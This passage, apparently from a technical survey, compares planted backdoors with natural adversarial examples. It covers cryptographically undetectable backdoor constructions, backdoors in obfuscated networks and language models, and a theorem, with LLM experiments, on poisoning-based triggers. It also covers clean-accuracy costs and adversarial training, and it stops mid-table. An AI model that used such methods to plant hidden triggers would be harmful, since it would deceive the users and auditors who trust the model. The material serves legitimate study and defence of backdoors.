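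The remedies differ as well. Fine-pruning, a defence that removes the internal units that stay mostly inactive on clean inputs and then briefly retrains the model, suits backdoors that use those units. It hardly helped when Tao and colleagues tried it on natural backdoors, because these depend on features the model also uses for its normal work. Natural backdoors also involve no dishonest supplier or poisoned dataset that could be replaced. Training the model to ignore the patterns already found is not enough either. After Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a network on images altered with ten universal perturbations, a newly computed one still fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%.

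## The case that a secret separates a planted backdoor from a natural weakness

If the same training data can produce a planted trigger or a natural one, the two may differ in who knows about them. Cryptographers have developed this idea furthest. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir treat a backdoor as a weakness that only someone with a secret key can use, whereas anyone may look for an adversarial example.

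Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it kept back and finds it as accurate as promised. The company then sells a "profile-cleaning" service, which tells customers how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so the model approves the loan. The bank's tests miss this because ordinary applications almost never contain the right digits.

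### A backdoor as a pair of algorithms

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as two algorithms. One trains a model $\tilde h$ and returns it with a key $k$. The other uses the key to alter an input:

$$(\tilde h,\,k) \leftarrow \text{Backdoor}(\text{data}) \qquad\qquad x' = \text{Activate}(x;\,k)$$

For any input $x$ the key-holder chooses, the algorithm must produce an altered input $x'$ that is within a set distance of $x$ and that the model puts in a different class. The change may be the same pattern every time, such as a yellow Post-it note, or the algorithm may compute a new one for each input.

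To state undetectability exactly, let $h$ be an honestly trained model and $A$ a test that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. Then

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1] - \Pr[A(h)=1]\big|$$

must be negligible for every efficient $A$. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size $n$, and "negligible" means that the difference eventually falls below $1/n^c$ for every power $c$. As before, $A$ has only query access in the black-box version and sees the weights in the white-box version. Either kind of undetectability implies that the backdoored model is about as accurate as the honest one, since otherwise measuring accuracy would be a successful test.

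A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing many inputs before and after the key-holder altered them does not help anyone else alter a new one to the same effect. The Post-it note is replicable because anyone who sees it on a stop sign can put one on another sign. The definition requires only that seeing these inputs doesn't help, because ordinary adversarial examples may be easy to find even without a backdoor.

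### The digital-signature construction

A digital signature scheme uses two keys. The owner of the private key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the public key can check it. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures on many others.

Goldwasser and colleagues treat one part of the model's input as a message and another part as a possible signature. The dishonest trainer adds a signature check that runs alongside the original classifier. If the signature is valid, the check sets the output; otherwise, the original classifier does. To activate the backdoor, the key-holder replaces the second part of the input with a signature of the first. The replacement can be hard to see. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the last binary digits of the values could hold 3,072 bits, and changing them would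 move no value by more than 1/255 of its range.

The construction works for any classifier and is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography makes the same assumption. The signature check is not hidden from a defender who reads the weights, so the defender can know that a backdoor exists. But they still could not activate it, because finding any input on which the backdoored model differs from the original would require forging a signature.

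### The random-features construction

For white-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues turn to a simpler type of model called random Fourier features. It computes $m$ cosines of the input and classifies by the sign of a weighted sum:

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The trainer draws the lists of numbers $g_i$ and the constants $b_i$ at random and never changes them. Training sets only the weights $w_i$.

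A dishonest trainer chooses a secret key $k$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $g_i \cdot k$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding the key to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn:

$$\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot(x+k)+b_i)\big) \approx \cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)+\pi\big) = -\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)$$

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the sum does too, and the model gives the opposite answer. This happens whatever the weights $w_i$ are, so the trainer can run the rest of the algorithm faithfully on the client's data.

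In directions unrelated to the key, the $g_i$ look like ordinary random numbers. Along the key they bunch into evenly spaced bands, called "Gaussian pancakes". Someone who knows the key can see the bands immediately, but a detector without it has to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE). Earlier work showed that CLWE is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of the same kind of problem for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

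The key is the same for every input, so this backdoor is replicable. Anyone who obtains one input before and after the change can get $k$ by subtracting one version from the other.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built a small working version with standard numerical software. With 64 input values and 1,200 cosines, the backdoored model was 68.8% accurate on clean inputs, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. Applying the key flipped 86.9% of predictions. The rate fell short because one parameter left $g_i \cdot k$ too far from the half-way point, and a stricter setting raised it to 99.8% or more. None of six statistical tests separated the backdoored model from a clean one, but stronger tests might. The proof concerns what happens as the model grows, and Collins and colleagues did not determine whether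 CLWE is hard at sizes as small as theirs.

### Four differences from natural adversarial examples

An input altered with the key is also an adversarial example in the ordinary sense, since it is close to the original and the model gets it wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues nevertheless give four ways in which their backdoors differ from adversarial examples that arise naturally:

1. A trainer can plant a backdoor even if the honest training algorithm always produces models without adversarial examples.
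2. Anyone can potentially exploit a natural adversarial example, while the backdoor requires a key known only to the trainer and the trainer's associates.
3. A client who verifies that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data can still receive a backdoored model, because the trainer may have tampered with the random numbers.
4. For inputs with $d$ values, the backdoor needs a change of size about $d^{\varepsilon}$ for some small $\varepsilon > 0$, whereas natural adversarial examples need about $\sqrt d$.

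The difference in size is large in theory. For an image with 150,528 values, $\sqrt d \approx 388$, while $d^{0.1} \approx 3.3$. But $\sqrt d$ is an upper limit. It comes from a geometric result that random points are very likely to lie within roughly that distance of the boundary of any non-trivial classifier, and real classifiers are often much easier to fool. The average change of 0.0065 per pixel that Szegedy and colleagues reported for AlexNet adds up to a distance of only about 2.5 over 150,528 values.

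The asymptotic comparison is also of little use for small models. Collins and colleagues built a version in which the key's length is twice the square root of the number of input values it changes. A key that changed 10 of 64 values therefore had length 6.3, not far below $\sqrt{64} = 8$. One that changed 40 of 128 values had length 12.6, slightly more than $\sqrt{128} \approx 11.3$.

A more serious objection is that an attacker may not need the key to exploit the model. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the 2022 paper never analyses whether someone without the key could find equally strong adversarial examples. For the CLWE construction, an efficient attacker without the key can do better than the key-holder, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The key still activates this backdoor, but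 it gives its owner no power that others lack.

The small-scale experiment suggests that the secret key may give an attacker little advantage. A random fake key flipped 48.9% of predictions, which Collins and colleagues interpret as chance level and as a sign that the backdoor responds only to the real key. But a rate that high also means that the model was not at all robust to changes of this kind. If different fake keys succeed independently, an attacker who tried ten of them on one input would flip the prediction about 99.9% of the time. The real key's advantage is that it almost always works on the first attempt.

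This objection does not apply to the signature construction when the original model is robust. The original model then has no natural adversarial examples, so an attacker without the secret key can create an adversarial example for the backdoored model only by forging a signature.

### A model that looks robust

The first of the four differences matters to anyone who wants to certify that a model is safe from perturbations. Suppose a training algorithm produced perfectly robust models, so that an honestly trained model $h$ had no adversarial examples within the permitted distance. If a dishonest trainer had an undetectable backdoor for that algorithm, every input to the backdoored model $\tilde h$ would still have an adversarial example nearby.

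Because the backdoor is undetectable, no efficient procedure can reliably approve the honest model $h$ and reject the backdoored model $\tilde h$. An efficient certifier that never approves a vulnerable model must therefore also reject $h$ almost every time. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this holds for any robust training method someone might invent, provided an undetectable backdoor exists for it.

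This argument is strongest against black-box certifiers, because the signature construction supplies a backdoor for every training algorithm. A certifier that can read the weights has better prospects, because the signature check may be visible there and because, in 2022, the white-box constructions covered only random Fourier features and a similar network with one hidden layer. The argument also applies only to perturbations at least as large as the key-holder needs, so certifying robustness to smaller ones remains possible.

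### Extensions to ordinary networks

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, achieved both white-box undetectability and non-replicability for any training method. They assume that one-way functions exist and that developers obfuscate every model before release, which means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand how it works. Because honest models are obfuscated too, obfuscation is not a sign of a backdoor. The proof needs a very strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, and the existing candidates are far too slow to use on real networks. The paper also extends the idea to language models using steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text. All of this work is theoretical.

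In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) started from trained image classifiers that people actually use, including ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, and added two random changes to some weights in the final layers. One is noise in every direction. The other is a small extra variation along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. A faint pattern added to the image activates this variation. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 93.5% to 99.6%. On road signs, it averaged only 60.8% to 75.0% and varied widely between runs.

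Their proof assumes that sparse principal component analysis is hard. The task here is to decide whether random vectors vary slightly more along some unknown direction with few nonzero coordinates. The proof compares the backdoored model with a reference model that has the noise but not the secret direction. If the assumption holds, no efficient test can distinguish the two with an advantage that stays above a fixed level as the layers grow wider. This guarantee is weaker than the 2022 definition, which requires the advantage to be negligible.

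Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object to the choice of reference model because honest training would not produce a trained model with added noise. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noise leaves nearly all predictions unchanged, so a sound detector would have to accept the reference model. But if a website that hosts models found a way to recognise such noise, it could reject every model that contains it and lose little, as long as honest developers never add any.

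Their accuracy figures also show that a real network can fall short of what the proof describes. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 reference model was 86.8% accurate and the backdoored one 78.3% on average. A defender who knew what accuracy to expect could often tell the two models apart with a simple test. For the vision transformer, the gap was only 0.2 percentage points.

Eggen and colleagues avoid added noise by strengthening a direction the network has already learned. They find the direction that best separates two classes inside the network, amplify it in the weights, and compute an input pattern that pushes images along it. They conjecture, without proof, that no practical test can detect the change. The direction is not much of a secret, since they assume that a capable detector could estimate it.

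The same patterns often worked on the clean model. On CIFAR-10, they turned deer into horses 64% of the time on the clean ResNet-18 and 90% on the backdoored one. For cars and trucks on a vision transformer, the figures were 91% and 95%. But for one pair of blood-cell types, the pattern never worked on the clean transformer and succeeded 89% of the time on the backdoored one. In the first two cases the attacker mostly strengthened a natural weakness, as one would expect from the account based on learned features.

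Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger kind of undetectability, which also holds against detectors with unlimited computing power. Their networks must have a random first layer $A$ that training never changes and that compresses $n$ whole-number inputs into $m$ values. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The trainer picks a random list $z$ of $+1$s and $-1$s and draws $A$ so that $Az$ is almost zero. Then

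$$A(x+z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax$$

and the network gives almost the same output for $x$ and $x+z$. This is the reverse of a usual adversarial example, in which a small change to the input greatly changes the output. It could still do harm in a system that is supposed to notice the difference.

They measure the backdoor's strength by comparing the closest pair of outputs that anyone else can efficiently produce with what the key-holder can guarantee:

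$$\text{strength} = \frac{\text{smallest output difference found without } z}{\text{largest output difference between } x \text{ and } x+z}$$

A strength above 1 means the key gives its owner an advantage. If standard lattice problems are hard, the strength grows roughly like $2^{n/m}$, while the best possible detector has an advantage of about $\sqrt{m/n}$. For a layer that compresses 100 to 1, ignoring smaller factors, the strength is about $10^{30}$ and the detector's advantage is about 0.1. The key is extremely powerful, but a detection advantage of 0.1 is not negligible.

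The honest networks in this result also contain such pairs of inputs, but nobody can find them efficiently because the first layer was not drawn with a particular $z$ in mind. Since the two kinds of network are statistically almost the same, the planted weakness differs from the natural one in that somebody knows where it is.

| Construction | Models | Undetectable to | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
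| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Black-box detectors | One-way functions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Random Fourier features | White-box detectors | Hard lattice problems |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network that is obfuscated after training | White-box detectors | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers, compared with noisy copies | White-box detectors, up to a small advantage | Hard sparse principal component analysis |
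| Eggen and colleagues | ResNet-18 and a vision transformer | White-box detectors, by conjecture | No proof |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | All white-box detectors, up to a small advantage | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for the key's power |

### A limit for backdoors planted through labels

In all these constructions the attacker controls the weights, the random numbers or the finished model. Most backdoor attackers in the literature control only some training data, as in BadNets-style poisoning. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who relies on the labels of that data cannot get the same kind of secrecy.

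The function $V(x)$ equals 1 if the input $x$ should activate the backdoor and 0 if not. For a single patch, $V$ is a simple rule, but it could also depend on sentence structure or on a secret key. The attacker draws inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$ from some distribution, labels them according to $V$, and trains the model on this labeled sample $S$. The theorem applies if the model gets information about $V$ only through the labels, so the starting weights and random numbers must not depend on $V$. The inputs must also come from the same distribution on which the attacker will use the backdoor.

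Let $B(M,x)$ be 1 if model $M$ gives the malicious output on $x$ and 0 otherwise. The proof is short:

1. Training on $S$ gives a backdoored model. If the attack succeeds, this model gives the malicious output on most inputs with $V(x)=1$ and on few with $V(x)=0$.
2. The function $h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S),\,x)$ therefore agrees with $V$ on most inputs. If the model misses a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and fires on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs, then $\Pr[h_S(x)\neq V(x)] \le \max(\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1)$.
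3. The attacker obtained $h_S$ from labelled examples alone, so the training procedure is itself a method for learning $V$.
4. A defender with an equally large labelled sample from the same distribution can run the same procedure and will succeed as often as the attacker did.

A defender can therefore efficiently learn any rule that an efficient attacker can plant through labels, with no more examples than the attacker used. A secret key does not help the attacker. If the attacker supplies the key with the input, a defender who sees the input can read it, and if the key affects only the labels, the proof still applies.

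The theorem's guarantee to the defender is modest in one respect, because someone who has the backdoored model and knows what the malicious output looks like can already test any input by running the model on it. The less obvious half of the result is that the attacker cannot use poisoned labels to teach a rule as hard to learn as a cryptographic function.

### Experiments on four language models

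Kaneko tested both halves on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, all of them models trained to follow instructions. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The attacker held a secret list of weights $w$ and trained the model to write a fixed hostile sentence whenever

$$(w\cdot x) \bmod 1024 \;\ge\; 512$$

In the easy version, $w$ picked out one secret position, so the rule was whether that number was at least 512. In the hard version, every weight was random. The defender fine-tuned the same model on as many labelled examples, to answer yes or no to whether an input was a trigger. Half of all inputs were triggers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

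| Triggers in the training data | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 48% | 50% | 49% |
| 100 | 58% | 57% | 51% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 76% | 49% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |

The attacker's figure averages two rates on new inputs: how often the backdoor activated on triggers and how often it stayed inactive on other inputs. The other three models gave similar results. Under the hard rule, the models still got 82% to 87% of their training examples right, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. Both rules were secret, but the defender failed only against the hard one, and the attacker failed with it too.

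With only 16 numbers, the hard rule is not secure by cryptographic standards. But it is hard for gradient-based training, which both sides used, so the experiment illustrates the theorem without testing cryptographic hardness.

In a second experiment, the backdoor fired only if a text contained all of $k$ chosen strings, with $k$ from 1 to 10. Kaneko tried six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 and recorded how many examples each side needed to reach 5% error. The attacker needed either the same sample size as the defender or the next smaller one. A third experiment used published text attacks. The attacker's and defender's accuracies were 86% and 84% for attacks based on sentence structure, 79% and 80% for writing style, and 90% and 88% for word statistics.

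### What the theorem leaves out

The result covers only reconstructing the rule from labelled triggers. It does not show that a defender can detect a backdoor, find a first trigger or remove the backdoor. Getting those triggers may be the hardest part, because an attacker can choose one that almost never occurs. In the second experiment, Kaneko also tested a defender who had the backdoored model but no labelled triggers and used an existing trigger-inversion program to propose inputs. For one or two strings, this worked as well as having true labels. For three to eight, it took about one step more data, and for ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

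Rerunning the attacker's procedure can also take a lot of computing power. If a backdoor was planted during a language model's initial training, defenders would have to repeat that training, which is possible in principle but beyond the means of most. The defenders in the experiments only had to fine-tune an existing model.

The theorem also does not cover information that reaches the model by other routes, such as weights or random numbers chosen by the attacker, or training inputs optimised against a secret. Because it requires training inputs to match those used in the attack, it appears to exclude some clean-label attacks too, including the one by Turner and colleagues, in which the attacker perturbs the training images but not the images used later. According to Kaneko, however, no known poisoning attack uses these routes to obtain cryptographic hardness.

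A secret key therefore distinguishes some backdoors from natural weaknesses, but it cannot define all backdoors. The company in the loan example could have such a key because it delivers the finished model. Someone who poisons a dataset with yellow squares and false labels has also planted a backdoor, but the trigger stays secret only until a defender has collected enough pictures of the squares.

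## How each attack affects accuracy on clean inputs

The bank in the loan example tested its model on applications it had kept back and found nothing wrong. Most careful buyers would run the same kind of test. Whether it can detect an attack depends on how the attack affects accuracy on clean inputs.

An adversarial perturbation does not affect accuracy on clean inputs, because the attacker changes neither the model's weights nor the clean test inputs. A classifier that gets 94% of clean images right will still do so after an attacker has computed a perturbation for every one of them. Only its accuracy on the perturbed images falls, sometimes to zero.

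A backdoor attacker changes the weights, which the model also uses on clean inputs, so clean accuracy could fall and the drop might reveal the attack. Gu and colleagues imagined such an accuracy check for BadNets, where the drop was usually under 1%. Researchers therefore judge a backdoor by its effect on clean accuracy as well as its attack success rate. *The Eminence in Shadow* reports clean accuracy, attack success rate, and the difference in clean accuracy between the backdoored model and one without a backdoor. Its attacker normally poisons only 0.01% of the training data, or 5 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

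### Why a backdoor can cost nothing

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, work out when an attacker can plant a backdoor without reducing accuracy on clean inputs. This depends on the model's spare capacity, meaning its room to learn an extra rule for inputs that don't occur in clean data.

The setting is a classification problem with two classes. Training picks a classifier with the fewest errors on the training set from a set $\mathcal{H}$ of possible classifiers, such as all linear ones. One classifier in $\mathcal{H}$, called $h^*$, labels every input correctly. The attacker uses dirty-label poisoning, with a trigger that doesn't change an input's true label.

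Let $D$ be the distribution of clean inputs, and let $X_1,\dots,X_k$ be separate groups of possible inputs. The classifiers can memorise these groups on top of $h^*$ if, for every choice of labels $b_1,\dots,b_k$, the set $\mathcal{H}$ contains a classifier $\hat h$ with

$$\hat h(x) = b_i \;\text{ for every } x \in X_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\hat h(x) = h^*(x)\big] = 1$$

The memorisation capacity is the largest number of groups for which this is possible. For a backdoor, the attacker must be able to produce the groups by adding a permitted trigger to inputs of one class.

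Manoj and Blum's main result is that an attacker can plant a backdoor without reducing accuracy on clean inputs if this capacity is at least 1, but not if it is 0. With a capacity of $k$, the attacker can plant $k$ backdoors with different triggers at the same time. Manoj and Blum describe the model as learning two classifiers, the correct one for clean inputs and one chosen by the attacker for inputs with the trigger.

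The road-sign classifier has this kind of spare capacity in its corner pixel. Clean pictures vary in at most 100 of its 101 input dimensions, so training can give the corner weight either sign. In general, if a linear classifier has $d$ inputs and the clean data occupy only $s$ dimensions, the spare capacity is at least $d-s$. The attacker may not need to know which dimensions are unused, because if there are enough of them, a random pattern lies mostly in them and will probably work as a trigger.

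A linear classifier has no spare capacity if its boundary must pass through a fixed point and the clean inputs fill a solid region around that point. Tilting the boundary then changes the label the classifier gives some clean inputs, so a backdoor must lower accuracy on them. The theorem rules out only backdoors that leave clean accuracy unchanged.

A classifier that is flexible enough can also have room for a backdoor when clean inputs fill the whole space. Suppose the input is a single number between 0 and 1, the correct label switches 4 times over that range, and the model can represent up to 10 switches. Memorising an extra group of wrongly labelled inputs takes two switches, one away from the correct label and one back, so the model can memorise at least 3 such groups. Each group can be a single point, which a random clean input has no chance of hitting.

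The number of poisoned examples that Manoj and Blum require doesn't depend on the number of clean ones. Up to a constant factor, it is

$$m = \frac{\text{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \log(1/q)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail and $q$ is the chance that the whole attack fails. The VC dimension, $\text{VC}(\mathcal{H})$, measures how flexible the classifiers are. It is the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible way.

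This fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 poisoned documents were enough however much clean text they added. It doesn't explain why the number stayed the same for larger models, because the VC dimension generally grows with the size of a network. For a large network, the formula also requires far more examples than real attackers use. The theorem is better at explaining why a backdoor can leave clean accuracy intact than at predicting how many poisoned examples it takes. Manoj and Blum also calculate the capacity only for simple classifiers, not for deep networks.

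Spare capacity does not help an attacker who wants to lower a model's clean accuracy. Suppose someone labels ordinary stop signs "not stop" without lighting the corner pixel. These examples contradict the correctly labelled stop signs, and the classifier has no unused weight that could separate the two groups. If the attack works, the classifier misreads ordinary stop signs, so a test of clean accuracy detects it. Manoj and Blum distinguish backdoors from other malicious training data because a backdoor attacker wants errors only on marked inputs, which the same test can easily miss.

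### Measured losses of clean accuracy

In practice, training does not always produce a backdoored model that keeps its full accuracy on clean inputs. Abad and colleagues planted five kinds of backdoor in four types of network, with poisoning rates between 0.5% and 20%, and compared the results with networks trained on unpoisoned data. The table gives their average results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first row shows the accuracy of the models trained without poisoning, and the other rows show the change in percentage points.

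| Attack | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 79.09% | 76.87% | 72.44% | 91.09% |
| BadNets: visible patch | −8.70 | −8.35 | −0.64 | +0.11 |
| Blended: faint overlay | −9.66 | −10.46 | −18.02 | +0.10 |
| WaNet: slight warping | −10.13 | −9.82 | −20.79 | −0.53 |
| AdvDoor: universal perturbation as trigger | −0.58 | −0.77 | −1.00 | +0.03 |
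| Narcissus: clean-label | −0.12 | −0.31 | −0.39 | −0.04 |

The vision transformer lost almost no accuracy on clean inputs. With 10,000 test images, chance moves a score of 91% by about 0.3 points, so most of the transformer's changes mean little. The other three networks lost 8 to 21 points in eight of the fifteen pairings of network and attack. The number of weights does not explain the difference, since VGG-19 has more weights than ResNet-18 or DenseNet-121 and had the largest losses.

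The choice of trigger mattered more. On the three older networks, the faint overlay and the warping reduced clean accuracy the most and were also the least reliable, with average success rates between 34% and 51%. A faintly altered picture is hard to distinguish from a clean one, so a network that learns to react to the alteration may also react to some clean pictures. AdvDoor succeeded at least 99% of the time on the same networks and reduced clean accuracy by at most one percentage point. Its trigger is a universal perturbation, which may already push images towards another class before any poisoning, so training has less to change.

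Narcissus appears to have little effect on clean accuracy partly because its attacker could poison only the target class, which makes up 1% of CIFAR-100, while the other attackers poisoned up to 20% of the data.

The losses were mostly smaller on the other two datasets. On MNIST, 18 of the 20 combinations changed clean accuracy by less than half a point, but warping reduced DenseNet-121's accuracy from 99.14% to 76.78%. On ImageNet, the largest loss was 1.4 points, for a patch on the vision transformer. AdvDoor and Narcissus hardly ever succeeded on either dataset, so their good clean accuracy there is little evidence that a working backdoor would preserve accuracy. The ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet without poison scored 57.72%, at least six points below every backdoored version. Poison is unlikely to have helped that much, and a problem with the unpoisoned training run seems more plausible.

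The poisoning rate can also have an abrupt effect. In one clean-label attack described in *BackdoorBench*, the model correctly classified 99% of a sample of clean training images when the attacker had poisoned 5% of the data, but only 92% when the attacker had poisoned 10%. *BackdoorBench* attributes the drop to the model no longer fitting the clean examples well. Class size probably matters here. These tests used CIFAR-10, where each class makes up 10% of the training set, so at the higher rate the attacker had altered every picture of the target class, leaving no clean ones for training.

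A user can notice an eight-point loss only if they know what accuracy to expect. The ResNet-18 with the patch backdoor scored 68.52% on CIFAR-100. In *BackdoorBench*, a network of nearly the same design without a backdoor scored 70.97% after basic training. Someone comparing the two figures would see a gap of under 2.5 points and might attribute it to a different training recipe.

### The clean accuracy cost of adversarial training

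Perturbation attacks can reduce clean accuracy indirectly, through the defence. Adversarial training looks for the weights with the lowest loss on attacked training images:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\, L(f_w(x_i+\delta),\, y_i)$$

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that adversarial training on the full training sets reduced clean accuracy, and that training against larger perturbations reduced it further. When they had few training images, particularly on MNIST, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, perhaps because the perturbed images acted as extra training examples with correct labels.

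They argue that the conflict may be unavoidable, using a simple data model. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature $x_1$ and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

The weak features are normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. If $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, the strong feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time. Each weak feature is nearly useless by itself, but the average of all 10,000 has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01. The sign of this average is right 99.87% of the time, so a classifier trained for clean accuracy will rely on it.

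An attacker who can change each feature by up to $2\eta = 0.06$ cannot flip the strong feature, which is always $+1$ or $-1$. But shifting every weak feature by 0.06 moves their average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and a classifier that relies on that average is right only 0.13% of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can escape this. If its error rate on clean inputs is $e$, then

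$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

With $p=0.95$, the fraction is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

The bound holds because some attacked inputs look exactly like clean inputs of the other class. Take an input with label $+1$ and a correct strong feature. After the attack, its weak features point to $-1$ while the strong one still points to $+1$. A clean input with label $-1$ and a wrong strong feature looks the same, so the classifier must treat both alike. Let $a$ be its error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is wrong, and $b$ its error rate on the others. Then

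$$e = (1-p)\,a + p\,b \qquad\qquad \text{robust accuracy} \le p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

A model that correctly classifies the clean inputs, which make up 5% of the total, will misclassify the attacked inputs that resemble them, which make up the other 95%. The bound follows because $p$ is at least one half.

More training data would not remove the conflict, which comes from the data distribution. A developer can still choose a classifier that uses only the strong feature. That classifier is 95% accurate with or without the attack, so in this example robustness lowers clean accuracy by about five points.

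### Whether the conflict is inherent

In the data model, the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the weak ones can take any value, so inputs of the two classes can be arbitrarily close together. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real image classes do not overlap in this way. They measured how close images with different labels come to each other in four standard datasets, defining the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel or colour value.

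| Dataset | Usual limit on the perturbation | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| Street View house numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The house-number figure excludes three duplicate or very noisy images, and the ImageNet subset also contained a few such images. In all four datasets, the distance between images of different classes is more than twice the usual perturbation, so an attacker cannot make two of these images identical by perturbing each by the usual amount.

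If every pair of classes is at least $2r$ apart, there is a classifier with perfect accuracy on both clean inputs and inputs perturbed by less than $r$. It assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible image. A perturbed image is less than $r$ from its own class and, by the triangle inequality, more than $r$ from every other class, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

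This shows that such a classifier exists, but it doesn't show that anyone can train one, because the rule requires a complete list of the possible images in each class and a developer has only a sample. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover existing datasets and do not prove that the underlying classes are separate. It also takes little for two photographs to count as 0.212 apart, since a difference of that size in a single colour value is enough.

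Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated part of the reply. They write that even if a perfect classifier exists, the most accurate models may still rely on fragile features, in which case training that prevents a model from using those features will reduce its accuracy. The two papers are compatible if a model could in principle be both accurate and robust on these datasets, but current methods don't produce one.

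Experiments by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues point to a problem with learning from limited data. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of clean test images. A network trained ordinarily scored 100% and 93.81%. Under attack, the adversarially trained network classified about 93% of training images correctly but only 43.51% of test images, so much of its resistance to attack did not carry over to new images.

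They then added dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it relies less on memorised details. With one variant of adversarial training, dropout raised clean accuracy from 85.55% to 86.43% and robust accuracy from 46.63% to 49.01%. On the house numbers, the best clean accuracy among the robust models was 95.19%, compared with 96.66% for ordinary training. On MNIST, adversarial training barely affected clean accuracy, even without dropout. One network scored 99.20% on clean digits after ordinary training and 99.31% after adversarial training.

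Adversarial training still lowers accuracy on clean inputs for harder datasets. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, Wang and Liu (2025) offer a different explanation. They compared a network's class scores for each image before and after a perturbation. In an adversarially trained network, the scores changed less on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed. They conclude that training has put too much emphasis on keeping the scores of these difficult images constant, and has left the boundary between classes too close to them. Another reading is possible, because an image that starts near a boundary needs only a small change in score to cross it, so successful attacks would tend to involve small changes anyway.

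Their remedy encourages the scores to change steadily between the clean image and the attacked one, so that an image halfway between them has scores about halfway between theirs. On CIFAR-10, this raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 82.92% to 83.20% and its robust accuracy from 46.74% to 48.00%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 56.56% to 58.22%, while robust accuracy fell from 25.02% to 24.88%. The gains are small, but the improvement in both figures on CIFAR-10 shows that the earlier method had not reached an unavoidable limit.

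### VanillaBench

Papers on adversarial training usually report the clean accuracy of the robust model but not that of an ordinary model. Bunzel's VanillaBench, from July 2026, adds this comparison. It covers 186 robust models from the RobustBench collection, and for nearly all of them Bunzel looked up the published accuracy of an ordinary model with the same or a related architecture. The table shows the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

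| Dataset and permitted perturbation | Robust models | Loss against a matched ordinary model | Loss with exact matches only | Loss against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
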